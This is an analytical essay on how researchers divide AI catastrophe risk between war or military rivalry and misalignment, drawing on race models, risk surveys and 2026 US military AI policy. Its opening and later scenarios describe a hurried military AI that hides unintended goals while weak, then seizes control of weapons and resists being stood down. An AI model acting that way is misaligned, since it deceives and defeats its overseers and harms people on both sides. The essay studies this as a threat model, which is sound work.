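# War-accelerated misalignment and the division of AI risk among sources

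## What a share of AI risk is, and which catastrophes are hard to place

Researchers who estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe often divide that probability among causes, such as AI systems that escape human control, wars, and people who use AI to do harm. Most imaginable catastrophes fit easily into one of these categories. The clearest exceptions involve both a war and an uncontrolled AI system.

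Suppose two major powers are at war, and one government has begun to think it will lose. Its military has an AI system that can plan supply routes and assign targets faster than any human staff. The engineers testing the system want six more months, but the government refuses and puts it in command of weapons and logistics. The system turns out to have goals nobody intended. It followed orders while it had little power, but it stops once it controls the weapons, fuel and communications network. Officers try to withdraw its authority and fail, and people on both sides permanently lose control of their own affairs.

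People who agree about every event in that catastrophe can still disagree about whether to count its deaths under war or under misaligned AI. An estimator who counts them under war will publish a larger share of the risk for war and a smaller one for misalignment than a colleague who counts them under misalignment, though both think the catastrophe equally likely. A reader who compares the two sets of figures, perhaps to decide whether diplomacy or technical safety research deserves more money, will think the estimators disagree about what is likely to happen, when they disagree only about how to classify it.

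### The terms

Researchers do not agree on how much harm makes a *catastrophe*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at harm to about a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the social and political order, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) at one million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. An *existential catastrophe* is one from which humanity never recovers its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Grey and Segerie also count permanent disempowerment by AI systems, so the opening example qualifies even if most people survive it. Philosophers still dispute the exact wording, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe*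 (Greaves) surveys the rival definitions.

The threshold for a catastrophe affects the division of risk among causes, because wars have killed millions of people but none has ended humanity. The pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, guessed that there is a 10 percent chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War before 2100, and a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of one that causes extinction. These are one person's rough figures, but the gap of ten to a hundred times suggests that war will look like a much larger source of risk to someone who counts catastrophes from a million deaths than to someone who counts only the end of humanity.

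*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on AI that rivals highly skilled people, uses a narrower test, under which the system must know that the developer did not intend the harm. The paper classes it as a mistake when an agent burns out a power line because it was unaware of overdue maintenance. If the system in the opening example had caused the disaster through ignorance, misalignment in this narrow sense would not be among the causes.

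*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Definitions vary here too. Shah and colleagues require that the harm go against the developer's intent, which seems to exclude an army that uses a targeting system as its maker intended. Grey and Segerie put autonomous weapons under misuse.

*Structural risk* is harm that comes from the situation AI creates, without a faulty system or an ill-intentioned user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate it with the First World War. On one reading, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. AI could have a similar effect if it made missile submarines easier to find, since a state that fears for its nuclear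 deterrent may strike early in a crisis. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, add that structural conditions also shape accidents and misuse, which people classify separately.

*Great-power war* is direct armed conflict between the world's most powerful states. There is no official list of these states; poppinfresh counts the United States, China, India and Russia. *Military rivalry* is competition between states for military advantage, which can last for decades without fighting.

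### What a share measures

A risk share is a conditional probability. Misalignment's share is the probability that misalignment brought the catastrophe about, given that a catastrophe happens:

share of misalignment = P(catastrophe through misalignment) ÷ P(catastrophe)

Suppose the century could go in 1,000 equally likely ways, and 100 of them include an AI catastrophe. If misalignment causes 60 of those 100, its share of AI risk is 60 percent, while the probability of a misalignment catastrophe is 60 in 1,000, or 6 percent. The share alone doesn't measure how large the danger is, and it can rise even if the probability of a misalignment catastrophe stays the same. If misuse causes 20 of the 100 catastrophes and governments find a way to prevent all 20, misalignment's share rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 percent.

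War's share of existential risk is the probability of war given disaster, which is easy to confuse with the probability of disaster given war. poppinfresh puts the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100 at about 35 percent, and the chance of an existential disaster due to such a war at 1 to 2 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability of disaster given war, roughly 3 to 6 percent. Dividing the same 1 to 2 percent by the total existential risk from all sources gives war's share, which would be 10 to 20 percent if that total were 10 percent.

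A share of AI risk depends on which catastrophes count as AI risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports an August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, which asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the one that occurred. Seventy-five people replied. The survey counted an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented, had anyone built one by then. One of the survey's authors replied that they did mean to include such cases and should have made this clear to respondents. Respondents could therefore have been dividing up different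 sets of catastrophes.

Shares add up to 100 percent only if the headings don't overlap and together cover every catastrophe. Covering every catastrophe is easier, since an estimator can add a heading for everything else. Clarke and colleagues did so in their survey, and "other scenarios" drew the highest median answer, 20 percent, against 10 to 12.5 percent for each named scenario. (These medians add up to less than 100 percent because medians of answers that each add up to 100 need not do so themselves.) Avoiding overlap is harder, and Clarke and colleagues wrote exceptions into their definitions to do it. For instance, their definition of misuse left out misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI. One author later acknowledged that the survey still had problems with overlap between scenarios.

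Shares also add up if each respondent can give only one answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models to choose exactly one of four options as the most likely primary cause of human extinction or a similar disempowerment by AI. Of the answers, 88 percent named rogue AI, meaning loss of control over the system, and 10 percent named an AI race, which Kauk describes in the prompt as competition that compels actors to deploy unsafe AI. The opening example fits both categories equally well. Kauk warns in the prompt that the causes can interact and asks for the most important driver, so the 88 percent figure combines judgments about how the catastrophe would happen and which of its causes matters most. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the models' training data, so they are better evidence of how a forced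 choice affects answers than of where the risk comes from.

Saeri and colleagues instead asked a panel of 272 experts for a separate probability for each of 24 risks. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organizations carry on as they are. Those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180 percent, so they cannot be shares of one whole. The total can exceed 100 percent because several catastrophes might happen in the same five years, and one catastrophe might fit several descriptions. The opening example could count under "competitive dynamics" (16.6 percent), which covers races that lead to the release of unsafe systems, or equally under "dangerous capabilities" (21.5 percent), which covers mass harm from misaligned systems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the dangerous-capabilities category overlaps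 with the one for weapons and cyberattacks.

### The chain from war to loss of control

The opening example is a case of *war-accelerated misalignment*, a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system that was deployed early, or with less testing, because of war or military rivalry. The example has six steps.

1. Rivalry or war: two states fight, or each prepares to fight the other.
2. Urgency: the leaders of at least one state come to think that delay is more dangerous than haste.
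3. Less testing or wider authority: they cut short the checks on an AI system, or let it decide things they would otherwise keep for people.
4. Deployment: the system goes to work where its decisions have large effects, for instance in command, intelligence or supply.
5. Misaligned action: the system acts on goals that nobody intended it to have.
6. Irreversible loss: people cannot stop the system or undo what it has done.

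Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe much the same path for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a great-power war. They call it the most speculative part of their study and decline to put numbers on it. Much depends on whether step 2 leads to step 3. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks some actors in a military conflict may knowingly accept a real risk of their own permanent disempowerment, while Kempkey and colleagues allow that commanders might instead become warier of systems they cannot predict.

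Step 3 contains two decisions, one about how much to test the system and one about what powers to give it. Even if the system passes every test its makers planned, the war contributes to the outcome if the system receives powers that no government would hand over in peacetime. If the system's wrong goals date from its training, the war still affects whether anyone finds them in time and how much the system controls when it acts on them. The first four steps can also happen without a catastrophe at step 6, because the hurried system may be aligned despite the risk one side took.

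War-accelerated misalignment is the main kind of *joint case*, a catastrophe to which both war (or military rivalry) and misalignment contributed. In another kind, a misaligned system provokes a war between states that would otherwise have stayed at peace. In a third, states have already filled their arsenals with AI weapons when something goes wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) point out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that such weapons, without sufficient control, would make a loss of control deadlier. Military competition then makes the disaster worse, whether or not it also makes one more likely.

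### With fighting and without

The chain does not need a war at step 1. Suppose the two powers are at peace, and each believes the other is a year away from a system that would decide any future war. One of them cuts its tests short and gives its own system control of its cyber defences and early-warning network. Steps 2 to 6 then follow as before. It would be odd to classify the outcome as a war, since there is no battlefield or enemy action, but the two states' fear of each other played the same role as the war in the opening example.

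The distinction can change published figures a good deal. poppinfresh separates three routes from great-power competition to existential disaster: tension that makes other risks worse, war that destroys humanity directly, and war that leaves the survivors too weak to withstand something else. poppinfresh left the tension route, which includes the hurried development of military AI, out of the numerical model because its effects were too uncertain to estimate. The 1 to 2 percent quoted above therefore covers only war. It excludes catastrophes that rivalry causes without fighting, such as the peacetime version of the opening example, so it is not the whole contribution of great-power conflict.

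Rivalry can also add to the risk under both headings at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China towards AI far more capable than people would make both war between them and human loss of control of the technology more likely. The resulting catastrophes could include wars with no misaligned system involved and losses of control without a war. Chin sketches these two pathways separately, one from an AI race through rising tension to war and one from a superintelligent system to human extinction, and remarks that real risks are more entangled. A catastrophe involving both war and loss of control would combine parts of the two pathways.

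Commercial haste counts as a different source of risk. A company that releases a system early to beat a competitor may cause the same disaster through the same final steps, but neither war nor military rivalry has contributed, because no state's military position is at stake.

### Three possible answers

One can call the opening example a war catastrophe, because the war started the chain of events and without it the engineers would probably have had their six months.

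One can call it a misalignment catastrophe, since the system itself took the last decisive action. An aligned system given the same authority in the same hurry would have obeyed the order to stand down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at this last step.

One can also count such a catastrophe under both headings, because removing either the war or the unintended goals would have prevented it. The shares may then add up to more than 100 percent. If ten of the 100 catastrophes in the earlier illustration are joint cases and the rest have one heading each, the shares total 110 percent.

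## How war and military rivalry can lead to the release of misaligned AI

The probability of a misalignment catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones: a system has unintended goals, tests miss them, the system gets enough power to do irreversible harm, and people fail to stop it. A conflict that makes several steps somewhat more likely can therefore greatly raise the overall probability.

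Suppose that in peacetime 10 percent of the most capable systems have dangerous unintended goals. Tests miss half of those, 20 percent of the ones missed gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, and people fail to stop half of those. The result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 catastrophes per 1,000 systems. Now suppose that in a war tests miss 75 percent, 40 percent of the ones missed gain enough power, and people fail to stop 75 percent of those. The result is then 22.5 per 1,000, 4.5 times as many, although no step became more than twice as likely. The additional 17.5 would not have happened in peacetime, so they are joint cases of war and misalignment. These numbers are invented and nobody has measured the real ones, but there is some evidence on how conflict affects each step.

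### What conflict does to each step

Haste affects testing most directly. Officers who must field a system next week will keep the tests of whether it works and drop those whose results matter only later, likely including the search for hidden goals. A system that behaves well while it has little power, like the one in the opening example, will pass any test of ordinary competence, and finding its real goals may take months.

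The United States cut its capacity for testing weapons the year before its 2026 campaign against Iran. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the independent office that oversees weapons testing to shrink from 126 civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. It was back up to 45 by September. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or closed. The remaining staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had taken on programs outside their expertise and that weapons may now reach troops with undocumented faults (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). GAO confirmed no case of this happening. Its findings cover all weapons, whether or not they use AI. Hegseth also justified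 the cuts by the money they would save, so rivalry explains at most part of them.

Speed can also give an AI system more authority without anyone deciding that it should have it. In the Iran campaign, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Palantir's targeting platform, Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this produced and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers can check targets at once, so the checking was not necessarily poor. But Kane and Chaudhry warn that people tend to defer to articulate recommendations that come with precise coordinates. An officer who approves whatever the system proposes has effectively let it make the decision.

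Secrecy limits who can find a model's faults. Outside researchers test commercial models and publish what goes wrong, but few of them can examine a model on a classified network. Their findings about the public version may also not apply to military versions, which the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train on classified data, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Even officials with clearance can have trouble finding faults. GAO found that a loss of secure workspace had made it harder for the testing office to oversee classified programs.

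Commanders will be reluctant to switch off a system they are using in combat, since they would lose its help at once and the enemy might take advantage. The Decoder mentions a Navy program that reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Staff who have stopped doing that work themselves cannot easily resume it during a battle.

The company that made the system might still want to intervene. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's approval. This is reasonable, because a supplier that can halt a military operation is a danger, as is an enemy who breaks into the supplier's network. The government can still switch the system off, but the company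 could no longer step in if a government at war would rather not act on a fault.

Conflict can also move money and people from safety to capability. This is the only mechanism that affects the first step, because the staff and computers that could make a system better aligned can usually make it more powerful instead. The public evidence for such a shift is thin. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports from another GAO review that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The empty posts may reflect trouble with hiring as much as a choice about priorities. Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 makes the reliability and control of AI one of its four aims without naming an office to pursue it or directing funds to it. Their objection is slightly too harsh,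 since the memorandum gives the defense and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard testing methods, though it provides no money for them.

### A model of the race

These mechanisms explain how haste causes harm, but not why a state that understands the danger would rush anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an explanation using a small mathematical model in which every competitor knows the risk and takes it.

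In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

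Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, with μ = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, and both have chosen a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ μ, or 0.0125. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.4, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. This is the equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

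If the two teams become bitter enemies (*e* = 1), winning is worth twice as much at any given safety level, so each team cuts safety until *s* falls to 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. In general, the equilibrium is *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety (*s* = 1) if that comes to 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

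| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| Only its own | 64% | 73% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 49% | 73% | 73% |

More enmity raises the risk in every row, and so does a lower μ, which means that skill matters less and cutting corners matters more. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers it, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. The least expected result is that two teams run the least risk when neither knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and one that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. So although secrecy towards outside reviewers hides faults, secrecy between states may reduce haste. Armstrong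 and colleagues note that secrecy between states also makes trust harder to build.

Judging by the table, the number of disasters a war adds depends on what the teams know. If no team knows its own strength or its rivals', doubling enmity raises the risk from 20 to 60 percent, and two-thirds of the disasters are due to the added hostility. If each team knows its own strength, the risk rises from 64 to 73 percent, and the added hostility accounts for about an eighth of the disasters. Great powers know a good deal about themselves and spy on each other, and in the model such rivals already take so many risks before a war that a war adds less.

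The model assumes that everyone is racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether states should race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. They first set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs leave out the dangers racing creates for the winner, including a misaligned takeover and a preventive war.

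Suppose those dangers cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. A state that trusts its rival to hold back now does best to hold back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. A state that expects its rival to race may still prefer to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this but think it implausible that a government could be certain of its rival's intentions, and they add that it can influence those intentions. Their reply is harder to sustain in wartime, because a government under attack has little reason to believe that the other side is holding back its best technology. Fighting could therefore turn restraint into a race even if the payoffs stayed the same.

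### What official policy permits

Military thinkers worried about this risk well before large language models reached the battlefield. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superior technology does not guarantee security, because an accident with one state's AI or engineered pathogen can hurt everyone. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst and former soldier, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that competition might still tempt states to cut testing short.

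Written US policy was cautious at that stage. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, such as one that only plans supply routes.

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, shifted its emphasis toward speed in an AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its technical meaning here, Hegseth is instructing the department to believe that delay is more dangerous than haste, which is step 2 of the chain from war to loss of control.

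Hegseth does not define "alignment", and the word has at least two plausible meanings besides its technical one. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "aligned" and "aligns" describe policies that agree with one another, so "imperfect alignment" could mean that offices have not finished coordinating. It could also refer to the values that companies train into their models, since Hegseth bans models whose ideological "tuning" makes their answers less objective. The technical meaning is the most natural one in a document about deploying AI models, and The Decoder reads it that way. Even so, Hegseth probably did not have in mind a system that seizes power. A model that sometimes misinterprets its instructions is also imperfectly aligned, and a commander might reasonably accept one.

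Hegseth's instructions call for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they hinder rapid fielding, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The department issued these instructions before the Iran campaign began, so an estimator who looked for shortened testing only after the fighting started would miss it.

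The Navy followed in July 2026 with its own strategy, which its AI chief had earlier linked to readiness for a possible war with China, according to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025). The Decoder reports that the strategy repeats the sentence about imperfect alignment as part of a "Wartime Approach". It also creates an AI War Council to approve, before any war begins, wartime changes to the rules on deploying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Officers who settle the rules in peacetime may think more clearly than officers under fire, but they may also give up checks that people in the actual situation would have kept. The strategy also moves decisions about risk "to the lowest level", in the words of the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). The people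 making those decisions would know the mission well but may know little about how the model was trained.

In NSPM-11, President Trump orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, controllable and "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives. Steerability in this sense comes close to the technical meaning of alignment. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum puts speed of adoption ahead of caution, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* finds new guardrails in it against models with undetected flaws. Both are fair readings of the text. The memorandum does not settle which order takes priority when a model is 30 days old and its tests are unfinished.

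It also orders a new version of the 2023 directive within 90 days. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a requirement for human judgment in its draft of the 2027 defense bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

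Evidence about China is weaker. The Decoder cites Georgetown University researchers who analyzed thousands of public procurement requests from the Chinese military and found that it was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, target acquisition and cyber defense. The requests reveal little about how carefully the military tests what it buys. In NSPM-11, President Trump states that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but gives no evidence. Even if this belief is wrong, it can do damage in a race, because each side acts on what it thinks the other is doing.

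### Why war might add little, or even help

Armies have strong reasons to avoid weapons that fail. A commander whose targeting system picks the wrong buildings wastes ammunition and may kill friendly troops, and soldiers soon stop using equipment they distrust. Kane and Chaudhry make this point against the 30-day rule, arguing that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, its operators will learn to bypass it. Fighting also quickly produces far more evidence about a system's performance than a laboratory can.

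This argument is strong for faults that show up in use. It is much weaker for a system that performs very well until it has enough power to act on its own goals, because each successful mission is a reason to trust it with more. It is therefore reasonable to think war fairly safe in this respect only if one expects dangerous systems to show small failures first.

The department can also reply that it was too cautious before. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, says it has historically deployed too little AI. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the new policy but agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone sooner. Cutting paperwork that never caught a fault does not make misalignment more dangerous, so a shorter approval process is not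 by itself evidence of more risk.

A large enough war might slow AI development. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war over the island could destroy the factories or cut them off. Companies would struggle to train larger systems, perhaps for years, which would give researchers longer to learn how to align them. But the chips already in data centers would keep running, and governments would probably claim many of them for military work, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A chip shortage would therefore delay the most capable systems but do much less to make existing ones safe.

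War might also reduce the number of competitors, if each government took over its national AI industry. In the race model, this can fully offset the increase in hostility. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. In the table above, the chance of disaster falls from 68 to 60 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 78 to 73 percent if each team knows only its own. It stays at 73 percent if everyone's capability is public. War would make the race more dangerous if enmity rose above 1, with each side preferring a disaster to the other's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out, but it may describe a government that expects to be destroyed if it loses.

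Perhaps the most serious objection is that commercial competition already causes most of the rush to release AI models. Under the January strategy, the military takes models that companies have already released, so competition for customers has largely determined how long those models were tested before the military gets them. A model that is misaligned on release would have been misaligned in peacetime too. Military rivalry adds to the risk after release, by shortening the time before military use and through the authority then given to the models and the secrecy around their use.

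Commercial and military haste are hard to separate cleanly, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has opposed some regulations by arguing that they would harm America's chances in the race with China. A company that wins looser rules this way is hurrying for commercial reasons while citing a military one, and it is hard to say how much of its haste would remain if the rivalry ended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also report an argument that haste does less harm than it seems to, because alignment researchers need powerful systems to study. That argument gives little reassurance about rushed testing, since a finding made after deployment may come too late.

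### How to measure the extra risk

The ratio to estimate is the probability of a misalignment catastrophe in a world with war or intense military rivalry divided by the probability in a similar world without it. Researchers can't measure this ratio directly because no such catastrophe has happened, but they can measure how conflict affects the separate steps that could lead to one.

If the department published how often its monthly board waives testing requirements, and what later went wrong with those systems, outsiders could see whether the waived tests would have caught the faults. Auditors could also compare the same commercial model in a military agency and a civilian one, so that commercial haste was the same in both. They could measure the days between release and use, the decisions each agency lets the model make without approval, and how long officials take to suspend it after a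 fault. Any gap would still partly reflect ordinary differences between soldiers and civil servants, so the auditors would want records from before the rivalry intensified.

Experiments could fill part of the gap. Researchers could randomly assign experienced officers to a simulated crisis or a calm exercise, give both groups the same flawed system, and count how many in each group field it. That would directly test whether urgency reduces testing, and would help settle whether commanders under pressure gamble or become warier. It would not show how people behave when they face actual defeat.

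The first step, how often powerful systems have dangerous hidden goals, is much harder to measure. But the ratio of wartime to peacetime risk does not depend on it, unless the conflict also changes how well companies align their systems. If war triples the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, then two-thirds of wartime misalignment catastrophes are joint cases, whether the peacetime chance was one in a thousand or one in ten. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree on what share of the wartime danger war adds.

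## Sources of risk, risk factors, and where taxonomies put military rivalry

Even if researchers established that war triples the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, they would still have to decide whether to list war as a separate AI risk. Many writers on existential risk decide this by distinguishing sources from risk factors. A *source* is a heading in the list, meant to name what brings the catastrophe about. A *risk factor* is a condition that raises the probability of catastrophes from other sources. If misalignment is a source and military rivalry only a risk factor, the risk in this example is listed entirely under misalignment.

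### Ord's button

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, tried to make the distinction between sources of risk and risk factors precise, and he explained the result in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He defines an existential risk as a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano. One can divide the total risk among such threats, or take any feature of the world and ask how much lower the total would be without it.

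Ord's example is great-power war. Imagine a button that guarantees there will be no such war over the coming century, and compare the probability of catastrophe before and after someone presses it:

contribution of great-power war = P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe after pressing the button)

Ord guesses that the button would remove about a tenth of the total, a proportion known as the *attributable fraction*.

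War's share of risk counts the catastrophes that happen through war, while the button measure counts those that would not happen without war. Great-power war could matter a good deal on the second measure even if no war killed everyone, because war makes governments worse at handling other dangers. Ord likes this measure because it expresses threats and risk factors in the same unit. He says people who worry about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who works to calm tensions between the United States and China, although asteroids pose far less than a 1 percent risk over a century.

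Ord adds that risk factors "don't have to add to one", because they overlap. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI catastrophes, 60 are caused by a misaligned system without war, 15 by war without a misaligned system, 10 by a misaligned system that fighting hurried into use, and 15 by something else. Eliminating war would prevent 25 of them, eliminating misalignment would prevent 70, and eliminating the other causes would prevent 15. These add up to 110 because the 10 cases involving both war and misalignment are counted twice.

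Suppose someone presses the war button first. The misalignment button then prevents only 60 cases, because the war button has already prevented the ten joint ones. In Ord's phrase, the second button no longer does "what it says on the tin". Each contribution is the difference between the present world and one in which somebody has pressed only that button. The figures are each correct, but they can't be added together.

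Ord is wary of arguments that need two disasters at once. If each has a one in 100 chance and they are independent, both happen only one time in 10,000, so the combination matters only if one makes the other more likely. This objection largely doesn't apply to military rivalry combined with misalignment, because the rivalry already exists and haste directly raises the chance that a dangerous system gets past its testers. Ord also accepts that a common condition can matter even if it only slightly worsens a large risk. Raising a 10 percent risk by a tenth adds one percentage point, while raising a one in 10,000 risk tenfold adds less than a tenth of a point. If misalignment is among the largest risks, as many researchers think, rivalry would be an important factor even if it raised that risk only modestly.

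### What the button removes

Ord expects the button to work by improving international cooperation and reducing weapons building, and he mentions the Cold War as perhaps a "cold example" of great-power war. Easing a rivalry brings these benefits as much as avoiding battles does. A button that secretly made fighting impossible would not affect the peacetime version of the opening example. If six of the ten joint cases came from peacetime rivalry, it would prevent 19 catastrophes instead of 25. If both governments knew that war had become impossible, they would lose much of their reason to hurry, though they might still race for wealth or political influence.

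An estimator who uses the thought experiment therefore has to specify whether the button removes fighting, the fear of fighting, or military rivalry altogether. Removing military rivalry fits war-accelerated misalignment best, because the definition covers haste in both wartime and peacetime.

The button also removes any good a war would do, such as slowing AI development by cutting off the supply of chips. If wars would prevent five misalignment catastrophes this way, pressing the button would let those five happen, and the total would fall by 20 instead of 25. Ord calls something that lowers risk a *security factor*, and a war can be both a risk factor and a security factor. Counting joint cases gives the number of catastrophes war helps to cause, whereas pressing the button gives that number minus the catastrophes war prevents.

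Kempkey and colleagues apply similar reasoning to smaller wars. They ask whether these wars make great-power war more likely, and whether they make catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI more harmful. They treat the direct harm of the fighting as a background assumption and set it aside. They thus study smaller wars as a factor in three other risks, one of which, great-power war, is itself a factor in further risks. They warn that when these routes share a driver, such as the spread of AI capabilities, someone estimating the total may count the same risk more than once. But when the routes reinforce each other, studying each separately understates the total. They flag the shared drivers but do not try to work out which error is larger.

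### Where taxonomies put the opening example

Few taxonomies of AI risk use Ord's test. Most sort catastrophes by what caused them, who meant harm or how events unfolded, and that choice determines where they place military rivalry.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside treat rivalry as one of four "risk sources". The four are malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, which they match respectively to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes. Under the race heading, they imagine military leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they build them, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they do not. Such leaders might rationally accept the 10 percent risk. The opening example involves the same decision, but its result, a system nobody can control, belongs under rogue AIs. In their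 closing discussion, they describe how a race can make loss of control more likely, but they give no rule for choosing between the headings. They hardly need one, because they want to find places to intervene, and they can recommend both international coordination against the race and technical research against rogue systems.

Their race heading covers more than military rivalry. It includes companies that rush products to market, with the Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 MAX as precedents, and disasters that involve no misaligned system. In one of their stories, a defence system detects an attack that is not happening and retaliates, and the automated forces on each side escalate the conflict. The first system malfunctions, but none of the systems has goals of its own. Counting everything under this heading as war-accelerated misalignment would therefore overestimate that risk.

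Chin also gives rivalry its own heading, "geopolitical risk", alongside sudden and gradual loss of control in a list of six. Chin finds the categories in earlier surveys fairly subjective and adds seven dimensions for describing any risk. One dimension records whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination of the two. The combination fits the opening example better than humans or AI alone, and an estimator could report it as a separate figure instead of assigning each joint case to one or the other.

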